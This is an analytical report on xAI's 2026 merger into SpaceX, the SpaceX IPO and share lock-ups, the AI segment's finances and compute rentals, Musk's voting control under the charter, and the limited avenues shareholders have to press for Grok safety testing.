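The accounts can't show whether owning X's data made Grok better. Grok improved in 2025, but xAI had used X posts before the merger, and the segment more than quadrupled its research spending that year. Owning X did little to reduce xAI's dependence on outside money. Even if the merger produced the entire $365 million increase in subscription revenue, that would have covered less than a tenth of the $3.9 billion increase in research costs.

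## The 2026 sale to SpaceX and the stock market listing

X brought xAI an audience but very little spare cash. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX had a profitable satellite business and was four months away from listing its shares, so the deal gave xAI's investors stock they could eventually sell to the public. xAI also no longer had to go back to those investors each time it needed money.

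### The terms

Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares. Press reports put the price of an xAI share at $75.46 and of a SpaceX share at about $527, which valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Series E buyers had paid the same price for xAI shares a few weeks earlier, so xAI's holders received no premium over that round's price.

At that price, a $250 billion valuation implies 3.31 billion xAI shares, about 180 million more than SpaceX exchanged or bought for cash. SpaceX already owned about 67 million of those 180 million. Staff options and unvested awards probably make up most of the rest.

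SpaceX split its stock five for one on 4 May. An investor whose 1,000 xAI shares became 143.3 SpaceX shares in February had 716.5 after the split, each worth a fifth as much as before.

SpaceX paid $2.9 billion in cash for about 38 million xAI shares, or 1.2% of those it didn't already own. The deal came within weeks of the scandal over Grok's sexualized images. Cash would have let an investor troubled by the scandal exit completely, but it isn't clear how many holders had that choice. The larger investors whose holdings are public, such as Humain and Kingdom Holding, ended up with stock.

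### What xAI's investors gained and gave up

xAI's investors gained a claim on Starlink's profits and, once SpaceX listed, a public market for their shares. Before the merger, an xAI investor who wanted to leave had to find a private buyer or wait for the company to arrange a sale.

In return, they lost any separate standing in xAI. The laboratory is now a SpaceX subsidiary, X.AI Holdings LLC. An investor who objects to how xAI releases Grok has to do so as one of many shareholders in a company that also launches rockets and sells internet access. If xAI had promised an investor regular reports or a veto in a private side letter, the investor would have needed a new agreement with SpaceX to keep those rights.

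The outside buyers of xAI's Series B to E shares also have less voting power now. Together they held about 1.3 billion xAI shares, which became roughly 900 million SpaceX Class A shares. If they had all kept their stock and voted together in October 2026, they would have cast about 1.5% of SpaceX's votes.

### Who approved it, and what SpaceX's investors took on

Musk's votes were enough to approve the merger at both companies. Neither is publicly known to have given its outside shareholders a separate, binding vote.

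SpaceX's existing investors had the stronger grounds for complaint. At the reported valuations, they gave up a fifth of the combined company for a business with heavy losses. Tunguz, who broke down the 2025 figures in the prospectus, put Starlink's operating profit at $4.4 billion and the rocket business's loss at $657 million. The AI segment's $6.4 billion loss turned their combined profit of about $3.7 billion into an overall loss of about $2.6 billion.

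The price looks less lopsided relative to revenue. xAI's $250 billion valuation was 78 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue, and SpaceX's $1 trillion valuation was about 65 times the revenue of its other two businesses. Both valuations depended on enormous growth, but SpaceX's other businesses were already making money.

Investors' public complaints since then have been about spending. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $73.5 billion, while analysts had expected $48.7 billion for the year. The shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading on the day of the results, even though revenue had beaten forecasts. Shareholders can evidently punish SpaceX for how much it spends on AI, but they haven't visibly done so over how xAI tests its AI.

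Google had been a SpaceX investor for years before xAI existed. The merger made it a part-owner of xAI, a competing laboratory, and it later became xAI's tenant.

### The listing

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 Class A shares at $135 each, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Trading began on 12 June. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 83,333,333 shares, and *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) put the total raised at about $85.7 billion. That is twice what xAI had raised from all its preferred-share rounds. Asianet Newsable reported that the listing price valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion.

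The new shareholders received about 5% of the company and 1% of the votes. They could not negotiate the terms, because buyers in a public offering can only accept them or not buy. SpaceX set aside up to 55,555,555 shares for small investors in seven European countries, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*. SpaceX also sold shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It would be hard to organize so many small shareholders behind a demand about Grok.

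SpaceX's statements about AI gave these buyers a reason to want speed. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the second amended version of the prospectus, estimated the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion a year, including $26.5 trillion for AI. It also promoted Grok's rapid releases, describing "one of the fastest iteration cycles in the industry".

### When holders could sell

Most existing shareholders had agreed to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period after the listing. SpaceX's lock-up ends in stages. Insiders got their first chance to sell after the second-quarter results in August, according to Fortune (2026). Carter (2026), in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*, set out the later stages:

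| Date | Shares released | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October 2026 | About 1.3 billion | The price fell about 9% that day |
| 8 December 2026 | Up to 797.6 million | About 6% of all SpaceX stock |
| 2027 | About 7.8 billion | Includes all of Musk's shares |

Some holders could have sold about 470 million shares in August if the stock had closed at least 30% above its $135 listing price, or $175.50, on five of the ten trading days to 6 August. It closed below $135 on all ten, so those shares stayed locked until the December release, which would otherwise have been only 328.4 million shares.

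The October release is the best test so far of what happens when early investors can sell. About 197 million shares were traded that day, roughly twice the recent average. Even if former xAI investors did much of the selling, their reasons are unknown, and investors who have made several times their money often sell some of their shares. The selling took no cash out of SpaceX, which had received its $85.7 billion in June.

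Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) gave a closing price of $125.33 for 4 August. That price and Carter's figures for other dates show how the investor with 1,000 xAI shares has fared.

| Date | SpaceX share price | Value of 1,000 former xAI shares | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February 2026, merger | $105.32, adjusted for the split | $75,460 | SpaceX |
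| 11 June, listing price | $135.00 | $96,728 | SpaceX |
| 16 June, highest close | $211.39 | $151,461 | Carter |
| 4 August | $125.33 | $89,799 | Axios |
| 4 December | $132.01 | $94,585 | Carter |

At the December price, Series B buyers' shares were worth almost eight times what they had paid, and Series E buyers were up 25%. The investor who put $100 million into the Twitter purchase in 2022 had a stake worth about $259 million. Buyers at the listing price were down 2%, and those who bought near the peak had lost more than a third. The losses therefore fell mostly on the newest shareholders, who never had a contract with xAI.

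### The AI segment's finances

The AI segment's losses shrank during 2026 while its spending on data centers soared. SpaceX renamed it "Super Intelligence" in the third quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, full year | $3.2 billion | Loss of $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | Tunguz |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | $15.8 billion | Gerut; Fortune |
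| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.56 billion | Probably a profit | $16.4 billion | Gerut; EconoTimes |

The AI segment had lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter. Its third-quarter profit is an estimate. SpaceX earned $2.79 billion from operations in the third quarter, including $2.37 billion from Starlink's segment, which leaves about $420 million for AI and rockets combined. The rocket business lost $542 million in the second quarter. Unless it earned more than about $420 million in the third, the AI segment made a profit. That is much sooner than SpaceX had forecast in its fact sheet for the listing, which, according to Benzinga, described a multi-year investment cycle before the segment became profitable.

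The segment can report an operating profit while spending more cash than it brings in, because the cost of a new data center is deducted from profit gradually, over the years that SpaceX uses it. In the third quarter, the segment spent more than twice its revenue on buildings and equipment. Peers noted in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX as a whole used up $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, on revenue of $7.8 billion.

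EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that advertising brought in only $538 million of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX credited the increase in revenue mainly to computing contracts, wider use of Grok and its purchase of Cursor, a coding tool.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX had agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor's maker. SpaceX's share count rose by roughly 400 million between the listing and mid-October, not counting the shares it sold to the public. At about $130 each, those shares would be worth some $50 billion, so SpaceX probably paid for most of the purchase in stock. A private xAI would have struggled to make an acquisition that large without asking its investors for help.

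### Renting computers to Anthropic

The biggest change in xAI's funding is that competitors now pay for part of its hardware. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to half of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue and about 25% of SpaceX's total.

Anthropic's payments probably began partway through the second quarter or at a reduced rate. One buyer, listed only as "Customer B" in SpaceX's filing, supplied 19.5% of the company's revenue that quarter, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* interpreted that figure as pointing to Anthropic. The amount is a little more than Anthropic would pay for one month at the full rate.

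Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 to use 110,000 Nvidia processors. ICT Business also lists Reflection AI, a smaller laboratory, among the customers. Anthropic and Google together would pay about $26 billion a year, enough to cover 40% of the AI segment's capital spending at its third-quarter pace.

But much of this income isn't guaranteed. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of contracted cloud sales, of which it had already delivered $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Google's payments alone would total about $30 billion over the life of its contract, so the reported figure seems to include only what customers can't cancel. Even if the remaining $12.5 billion were all due from Anthropic, it would cover only ten months of Anthropic's payments, so Anthropic can probably leave well before a multi-year contract would end.

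Anthropic rents processors from SpaceX for $15 billion a year, which gives Anthropic more financial leverage over xAI than any single shareholder has. It could threaten to stop paying, while an unhappy shareholder can only sell stock to someone else. But Anthropic needs the processors, and SpaceX could rent them to another laboratory or use them to train Grok. A demand from a competitor to make Grok safer would also look self-serving.

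Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues that the AI boom ultimately needs customers outside the technology industry, EconoTimes reported. If Anthropic and Google can't earn enough from their own customers, they may rent fewer computers just as SpaceX finishes building more.

### Whether xAI still needs any one investor

Even a very large investment would now pay for only a short period of xAI's growth. The $10 billion that Nvidia reportedly put into Series E would cover less than two months of the AI segment's capital spending at the third-quarter rate, and Humain's $3 billion would cover about 17 days. In 2024 or 2025, losing an investor that size could have left xAI with a serious funding gap, but SpaceX could now replace the money from its own cash.

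SpaceX as a whole still depends on outside money. Its cash at the end of September would cover about eight months of capital spending at the same pace, not counting its other investments or income from customers. But its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, according to Carter, more than twice the third-quarter figure. Revenue at that level would reduce SpaceX's need for new money. If it falls short, the lenders on the next big deal will be in a better position to set conditions than any of xAI's original shareholders.

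## How Musk's voting control works

Musk already had a majority of xAI's votes before SpaceX bought it, but little is public about how he held them. SpaceX had to publish its charter, which sets out shareholders' rights, to list its shares. The charter would let Musk keep choosing most of the board even if he sold nearly all his stock.

### xAI as a private company

Musk became xAI's chief executive and a director in March 2023. While xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder. It isn't clear whether xAI ever produced one.

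xAI gave up the status in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI over whether that company had abandoned its own founding mission, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

Benefit-corporation laws usually let shareholders and directors, but not the public, sue if a company ignores its stated purpose. xAI's investors might therefore have been able to sue over harm to society, though their case would probably have been weak against a founder with most of the votes. Without that status after May 2024, they would have had to argue harm to the company itself.

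Several basic facts about those years appear never to have become public, including Musk's exact share of the stock and votes, the full membership of the board during the large funding rounds, and any private agreement that limited his powers. After the merger with X, he was xAI's chief executive, president and treasurer, so few other people there can have had much formal authority.

### What the charter gives Class B shares

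SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Its amended prospectus, filed on 3 June 2026, describes the charter that took effect with the listing. Under that charter, Class B shares carry ten votes each and have other protections.

Class B holders, voting alone, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. On a board of eight, 51% is 4.08, so they elect five. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has enough votes to choose those as well.

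Some companies allow cumulative voting, in which shareholders can put all their votes behind one candidate. SpaceX doesn't, but cumulative voting would make no difference with only three seats open to everyone. A group would need more than a quarter of the votes to be sure of winning one, and SpaceX's outside shareholders have less than a fifth. If all eight seats were open, a group would need just over 11%, and the outside shareholders could win a seat by voting together.

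A board can normally dismiss the chief executive, but SpaceX's board can't dismiss Musk. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds about 93% of Class B. If directors thought he was releasing a dangerous version of Grok, he could remove them without waiting for a meeting, because the charter lets holders with enough votes act by written consent, without notice to anyone else.

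Class B holders also get a separate vote on any change to their rights and on certain mergers and sales. Class A holders get no separate vote on anything, because the charter opts out of the class votes that Texas law would otherwise require.

SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities the charter permits. If a holder sells a Class B share, it becomes a Class A share, with one vote instead of ten. Gifts, pledges to lenders and agreements to let someone else vote the share can have the same effect. The charter makes exceptions for transfers to family members, some trusts and estate planning, so Musk's heirs could inherit shares that still carry ten votes each.

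The 51% rule lasts for as long as a single Class B share exists, and the ten votes have no expiry date.

A future investor could still get real power through preferred stock. The board can create up to 2.4 billion preferred shares and choose their voting rights without asking shareholders. If SpaceX badly needed a fund's money, the fund could ask for preferred shares with a veto over, for example, the release of any model that failed a safety test. The charter doesn't rule this out, but the board, which Musk chooses, would have to agree.

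### Counting the votes

As of 1 May 2026, Musk had 849.5 million Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 5.569 billion Class B shares, which carry ten. Together they gave him 56.5 billion of the 66.5 billion votes, or 85.1%.

This total includes two kinds of shares that he didn't fully own. About 1,302 million are award shares, which he can vote now but will keep only if SpaceX meets very ambitious targets. Another 350 million are shares he has the option to buy, which carry no votes until he buys them. Excluding both, he held 42.4% of the stock and 40.0 billion of the 49.9 billion votes, or 80.1%. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported similar figures of 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes.

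The listing diluted him slightly. The table uses the May share counts and adds the 555.6 million shares in the main offering.

| What the count includes | Musk's votes | All votes | Musk's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the listing, with options and award shares | 56.5 billion | 66.5 billion | 85.1% |
| After the listing, with options and award shares | 56.5 billion | 67.0 billion | 84.4% |
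| After the listing, without options | 53.0 billion | 63.5 billion | 83.5% |
| After the listing, without options or award shares | 40.0 billion | 50.5 billion | 79.3% |

The third row best measures how many votes he could cast just after the listing. Fortune (2026) gave 82.4%, the figure on the prospectus's cover. It also leaves out the options, but it seems to use share counts from 31 March, when there were about 93 million more Class B shares.

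The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, gives a higher figure in its letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It says Musk's control would rise from 85.1% to 88.4% with the listing. But selling one-vote shares to the public can only reduce his percentage, so 88.4% is probably a mistake for 84.4%.

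In August a regulatory filing put Musk's stake at 48.4% of SpaceX, or 6.42 billion shares, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). The percentage is higher than 42% mainly because it includes his award shares and options. The two figures imply a total of about 13.26 billion shares, fewer than SpaceX's whole stock plus his options. The filing rules probably explain the gap, because they treat Musk's Class B shares as if he had converted them to Class A but leave out other people's Class B shares. Without the options and award shares, he owned about 40% of the company after the listing.

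### How much stock it would take to outvote him

Shareholders had 63.6 billion votes after the listing, including those from the extra shares the banks bought in June. Musk had 53.0 billion votes and everyone else had 10.6 billion. SpaceX would have to issue about 42.5 billion more Class A shares to other people before his share of the votes fell to half.

At the early December price, those shares would cost $5.6 trillion, about three times what SpaceX is worth. The charter doesn't allow that many either, since it authorizes 36.1 billion Class A shares and about 7.6 billion existed after the listing. If SpaceX issued all the rest to other people, Musk would still have about 58% of the votes, or just over half without his award shares. Raising the limit would require a charter amendment, which he could block.

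Acquisitions paid for in stock therefore reduce Musk's control very little. The $60 billion purchase of Cursor lowered his voting power by less than one percentage point, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026). If SpaceX had bought a company worth $1.5 trillion entirely with Class A shares at $132 each, it would have added 11.4 billion votes, and Musk would have kept 71% of the votes even if he had received none of the new stock. SpaceX could also pay with Class C shares, which have no votes and of which its charter authorizes 10 billion.

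Even if Musk lost his overall majority, he would still elect five of the eight directors through Class B. Other people own only about 384 million Class B shares, so if they kept them, he could sell all his shares except slightly more than 384 million Class B shares and still hold most of the class. He would then own about 3% of SpaceX and cast 19% of the votes on ordinary questions, but he would choose most of the board and nobody could dismiss him. His losses from a bad decision would be a small fraction of what they are now.

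Musk doesn't need to go that far to raise cash. Once his lock-up ends in 2027, he could sell all his Class A shares, worth about $112 billion at the December price, and lose very few votes.

### The Mars and data-center awards

The award shares come from two grants. Both carry votes now, although Musk hasn't met the conditions for keeping any of the shares.

| | Mars award | Data-center award |
| --- | --- | --- |
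| Granted | 13 January 2026 | 23 March 2026 |
| Class B shares | 1 billion | 302 million |
| Market value targets | 15 steps, from $0.5 trillion to $7.5 trillion | 12 steps, from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion |
| Other condition | A permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars | Data centers off Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year |

Reaching each market value target releases a portion of the shares, but only if SpaceX has also met the award's other condition. At its early December value of $1.79 trillion, SpaceX was above the first three market value targets for the Mars award and the first two for the data-center award. Musk still can't keep any of the Mars award shares until there is a city on Mars, or any of the data-center award shares until there are 100 terawatts of computing in space. By comparison, the world's electricity generation averages about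 3.5 terawatts.

The data-center award began in November 2025, when xAI promised Musk stock if its valuation rose. After the merger with SpaceX, this became a right to SpaceX Class A shares equal to 0.2% of the company at each of 12 valuation steps. He had already reached the first step and received 25.2 million shares.

In March, SpaceX canceled those shares and the rest of the award and gave Musk 302 million Class B shares instead. The maximum number of shares hardly changed, since 302 million is about 12 times 25.2 million. But the exchange raised his votes from 25 million to 3 billion, all of which he could cast immediately. In return, he gave up shares he had already earned and accepted the condition about data centers in space.

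The two awards together raised Musk's share of the votes from about 80% to 84% before the listing, not counting his options. He would have controlled SpaceX without them. Their larger effect is to protect his control against dilution. SpaceX would have to issue about 42.5 billion new Class A shares to bring him down to half of the votes, compared with about 29.5 billion without the award shares.

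Musk must stay employed at SpaceX for the shares to vest, which gives him a reason not to leave. The targets are tied to a higher share price and large amounts of building. None of them depends on how xAI tests its models or whether Grok causes harm.

### The board

SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one person has more than half the votes for directors. It is therefore exempt from needing a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees for pay and nominations. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions.

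| Director | Main position | Elected by | Independent, according to SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX's chief executive and chairman | Class B | No |
| Gwynne Shotwell | SpaceX's president | Class B | No |
| Antonio Gracias | Head of Valor | Class B | No |
| Donald Harrison | Google's head of partnerships and corporate development | Class B | Yes |
| Luke Nosek | Managing partner of the venture firm Gigafund | Class B | Yes |
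| Ira Ehrenpreis | Managing member of the venture firm DBL Partners | All shareholders | Yes |
| Randy Glein | Managing partner of DFJ Growth | All shareholders | Yes |
| Steve Jurvetson | Co-founder of the venture firm Future Ventures | All shareholders | Yes |

Nasdaq's definition of independence mainly concerns jobs and payments, and a director can meet it despite long personal or business ties to the chief executive. Nosek co-founded PayPal with Musk and has been on SpaceX's board since 2008. Ehrenpreis is also a Tesla director, and Jurvetson was one until 2020. Glein attended SpaceX's board meetings as an observer for 17 years before becoming a director in February 2026.

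Harrison's position is unusual because Google invests in SpaceX, competes with xAI and is now a large SpaceX customer. The board considered Google's dealings with SpaceX when it judged him independent, and noted that they hadn't exceeded 5% of either company's revenue in any of the last three years. Google's rental payments for computing capacity began later. If SpaceX's revenue in early 2027 matches its finance chief's forecast, about 8% of it will come from Google, so the board may have to reconsider his independence.

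None of the directors' official biographies mentions work on AI safety. Nosek probably has the closest experience, as he was on the board of the AI laboratory DeepMind before Google bought it. SpaceX set up two board committees for the listing, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. The audit committee helps oversee legal compliance, which would cover violations of deepfake laws. Neither committee's listed duties include reviewing AI models before release.

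### Freedom to take business elsewhere

Directors normally owe their company the first chance at a business opportunity in its field. SpaceX's charter waives much of this right. If someone offers a SpaceX director an AI company, the director can generally take it to another business, unless the offer came expressly and solely because of the director's role at SpaceX. SpaceX also promises to cover directors' costs if someone sues them over such a choice.

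The rule is useful to venture capitalists, who evaluate start-ups for a living and might otherwise refuse to join the board. It matters more for Musk because he runs several other companies. Tesla already works on AI, and the Council of Institutional Investors pointed to two joint projects with SpaceX, Terafab and Macrohard, as possible conflicts of interest.

It also gives him leverage over anyone who wants to restrain xAI. If directors or lenders demanded limits he disliked, he could develop his next AI product at Tesla or at a new company, leaving SpaceX's shareholders with a less valuable laboratory. An investor betting mainly on Musk would have to consider that risk before pressing him about safety.

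### Musk's case for control

Musk has argued for more voting power mainly at Tesla. In January 2024 he said he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes as it moved into AI and robotics. In remarks quoted by Teslarati, he said he wasn't seeking more money: "I just want to be an effective steward of very powerful technology." He also said two classes of stock "would be ideal". In a post on X the same month, he wrote, "Money doesn't matter if powerful technology goes awry."

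The argument for founder control is partly about safety. Ordinary shareholders might want an AI company to release a profitable model too early, and a hostile buyer might want the technology for worse purposes. A founder with secure control could refuse both. At SpaceX, for example, Musk could delay a version of Grok for six months, and angry shareholders could not vote him out.

But he also told Tesla's investors that 25% was a suitable figure because others could still outvote him if necessary. If powerful technology needs a steward whom others can overrule in an emergency, SpaceX's charter doesn't provide one, because Musk holds 85% of the votes. Semafor noted the contrast between that share and his complaint about having too little say at Tesla.

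### Should unequal votes expire?

The business case for unequal voting rights is strongest when a company is young. A founder may understand a difficult project much better than investors do, and some projects lose money for years before they succeed. Secure control lets the founder continue without persuading the market every quarter. Investors who dislike the arrangement can decline to buy the shares, and those who accept it can pay less. The Council of Institutional Investors, which opposes unequal voting rights, agrees that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value".

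The case for founder control weakens with time. A founder who was the best person to run a rocket company in 2002 may not be the best person to run an AI laboratory in 2035, but he would still control the vote. He can also sell stock and keep control, as the 3% example shows, and so lose less money from mistakes. Buyers at the listing could consider Musk's record when deciding what to pay, but they couldn't judge heirs who may one day hold his shares.

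The council also believes, but gives no figures to show, that unequal votes tend to protect managers from being replaced and to reduce a company's value in the long run. The evidence from SpaceX is mixed. Musk's control didn't prevent Starlink from becoming very profitable, but it let him merge xAI into SpaceX without a separate vote of the other shareholders.

The council prefers one vote per share from the start. If a company insists on unequal votes, the council wants them to end within seven years of the listing, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. For SpaceX, that deadline would be June 2033.

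An expiry date would still leave Musk with much of his influence. If every share had carried one vote just after the listing, he would have had about 46% of the votes, including his award shares. He would probably have won most contests, because many shareholders don't vote. But without a majority, he could have been defeated if nearly all the other investors voted against him. His share of the votes would also have been almost twice the 25% he asked for at Tesla.

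## What a dissatisfied shareholder can still do

Shareholders who can't outvote Musk can still make proposals, sue, sell or complain in public. Suppose a pension fund called Harbor bought 3.7 million SpaceX shares at the listing for about $500 million. It wants SpaceX to publish safety test results before releasing each new version of Grok. In early December 2026 its shares were worth about $488 million and carried about 0.006% of the votes.

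### Putting a proposal to a vote

Harbor could propose a resolution asking for the tests. Texas lets listed companies restrict shareholder proposals, and SpaceX's bylaws adopt the restrictions. A shareholder, or a group acting together, must:

- own voting shares worth at least $1 million, or 3% of all voting shares, when it submits the proposal
- hold that amount for at least six months before the meeting and until the meeting ends
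- solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power, meaning ask them for their votes.

A shareholder can meet the rule's ownership requirement with $1 million of SpaceX stock, or about 7,600 shares at the early December price. Harbor owns almost 500 times that many. It bought at the listing, so it will meet the six-month holding requirement on 12 December 2026, in time for any annual meeting in 2027. The Council of Institutional Investors mentioned only the 3% option in its letter to SpaceX. That option alone would shut out almost everyone, because 3% of SpaceX costs more than $50 billion.

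The 67% condition covers only the votes Harbor must ask for, so Harbor could meet it and still lose badly. Musk has more than 80% of the votes, so writing to every other shareholder would reach only about a quarter of the required voting power. Read literally, the bylaw might accept a request sent to Musk alone, although SpaceX could dispute that. Harbor would still have to pay to reach other shareholders if it wanted their support.

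A resolution normally needs a majority to pass. Shareholders other than Musk together held about 17% of the votes after the listing, so Harbor would lose if he opposed its resolution. But if 9% of all votes were in favor, Harbor would have won more than half of the votes Musk doesn't hold. Even a victory might not force SpaceX to act, since shareholder resolutions are usually only requests. Tesla's board, for example, bought xAI stock after a proposal to do so had failed.

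The ownership and solicitation rules don't apply to nominations for the board. Harbor could nominate an expert in AI testing for one of the three seats open to all shareholders if it gave SpaceX advance notice. Musk has enough votes to defeat the nominee, but the campaign would give Harbor a reason to raise the subject with every other large investor.

Harbor could also try to call a special meeting, which requires the support of holders of at least 50% of the voting shares. This rule seems to count shares rather than votes, and investors other than Musk held about 54% of the shares after the listing. They could therefore call a meeting against his wishes, but only if holders of more than nine-tenths of their shares agreed.

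### Suing on SpaceX's behalf

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. The company typically receives any damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Last Dance in Delaware Court Consolidated by Chief Judge*, so Harbor would benefit only as a part-owner of SpaceX. A change in SpaceX's procedures would be more useful to Harbor, and plaintiffs sometimes ask for such changes. In one case described in Tesla's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a shareholder wants reforms to Tesla's governance and internal procedures as well as money.

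SpaceX's bylaws allow a derivative suit only from a shareholder or group with at least 3% of the company's shares, with no alternative threshold of $1 million. SpaceX had about 13.08 billion shares at the listing, according to Fortune (2026), so 3% was worth $53 billion at the listing price. It has since issued more shares, mainly to buy Cursor. At the $127.44 price in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026), 3% was worth about $52 billion, and a week later it was worth about $54 billion.

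Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, put the figure at roughly $37 billion in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). He used SpaceX's $1.25 trillion valuation from the February merger, which the listing later raised.

Harbor would need about 110 funds of its own size to reach 3%. The Council of Institutional Investors' members together manage about $5.2 trillion. If they had 1% of that money in SpaceX, they would come close to the 3% floor, but every one of them would have to join the suit and keep its shares until the case ended, because the floor applies throughout.

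Valor may be the only outside investor that can sue by itself. It reportedly holds about 4% of all SpaceX shares, above the 3% minimum. Anyone who owned 3% of SpaceX in Class A shares would have had more than 5% of that class, and before the listing SpaceX named only Musk and Valor's head, Antonio Gracias, as holding that much. But Gracias is on SpaceX's board and would probably be a defendant, and Valor also collects rent on xAI's chips.

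A group that reached 3% would still have to rebut at least one of the presumptions Texas law makes about directors of a listed company: that they acted in good faith, with adequate information, in the company's interests and in compliance with the law. It would then have to prove that a director breached a duty, and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

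Suppose SpaceX's directors let xAI release a version of Grok without asking for any test results, and SpaceX then paid $5 billion in fines. The directors wouldn't be liable for carelessness alone, but they might be if emails showed they knew the release was illegal. The rule therefore discourages directors from knowingly breaking the law but does little to make them investigate, and a cautious director might even prefer not to see the test results.

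### Suing over the fund's own losses

Harbor could also sue on its own behalf if SpaceX misled investors. Federal disclosure law doesn't generally require a company to publish its product tests, but it forbids statements to investors that are false or misleading on an important point. If SpaceX said that outside experts had tested every version of Grok when they hadn't, and the share price fell when this came out, Harbor could claim for its losses.

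Disclosure law also requires SpaceX to report significant legal risks. Its first quarterly report as a listed company covered litigation over Grok's sexualized deepfakes and disclosed more than $350 million set aside for probable litigation costs, according to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026). Harbor can therefore learn something about what Grok's failures cost SpaceX, but not what xAI's tests found before a release.

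The bylaws send every dispute between SpaceX and its shareholders to the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. If a court makes a final ruling that the Business Court can't hear a case, the case goes to private arbitration in Houston. Manesh points out that most fraud claims will end up in arbitration, because only federal courts can hear cases under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

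| Harbor's claim | Where it would go | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors breached their duties to SpaceX | Texas Business Court | The 3% floor and the presumption in favor of directors |
| The listing prospectus was misleading | Texas Business Court | Harbor must show that its shares came from the offering |
| SpaceX committed fraud in its statements to investors | Arbitration | Harbor must bring the case alone, largely out of public view |

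Shareholders give up the right to a jury in all these cases. They also can't bring a class action, in which many investors with the same complaint sue together and share the cost. Harbor could afford to bring its own case, but someone who lost $300 on 100 shares could not. If shareholders file more than three similar arbitration claims within three years, all but the first must wait, and SpaceX and each shareholder split the fees equally unless the shareholder wins on every claim.

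Secrecy may be a bigger problem for Harbor than cost. Arbitration is usually private, and SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders and the company to file any court challenge to the result under seal, as far as the law allows. Even if Harbor won damages by proving that xAI had skipped its safety tests, the public might never see the evidence.

A claim over the listing prospectus would stay in court. Investors who bring one don't have to prove that SpaceX meant to deceive them, but they must trace their shares to the offering. Harbor can probably do this because it bought directly in the offering. The Council of Institutional Investors warned that later buyers would struggle to trace theirs, because the lock-up let early investors start selling in August and their shares can't be told apart from those sold in the offering.

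SOC Investment Group, a shareholder activist, says SpaceX's prospectus left out key details of the xAI purchase, including the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). An investor could try to build a case on that claim, but the potential damages are small for now. At the early December price, Harbor had lost about $3 a share, or $11 million in total.

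No court appears to have ruled on SpaceX's terms yet. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, published after the listing, called them "novel and untested". Lawyers told Law360 that investors would certainly challenge the terms, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

Manesh thinks the ban on class actions is strongest in arbitration, where a federal law supports it, and weaker in the Business Court. Ervine, in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (2026), expected the terms to prevent or discourage most suits. A successful challenge to the arbitration clause might not help Harbor much, since the bylaws would then send the case to a federal court in Houston. The terms don't bind regulators, so Harbor could still take evidence of a false statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

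### The Tesla shareholders' case against Musk

Tesla shareholders have been trying since 2024 to hold Musk liable for founding xAI. On 13 June that year, the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and others sued him and Tesla's directors in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024). They said he had started a competitor while running Tesla and moved talent and resources to it. In their complaint, they called the idea that a chief executive could do this with his board's approval "preposterous".

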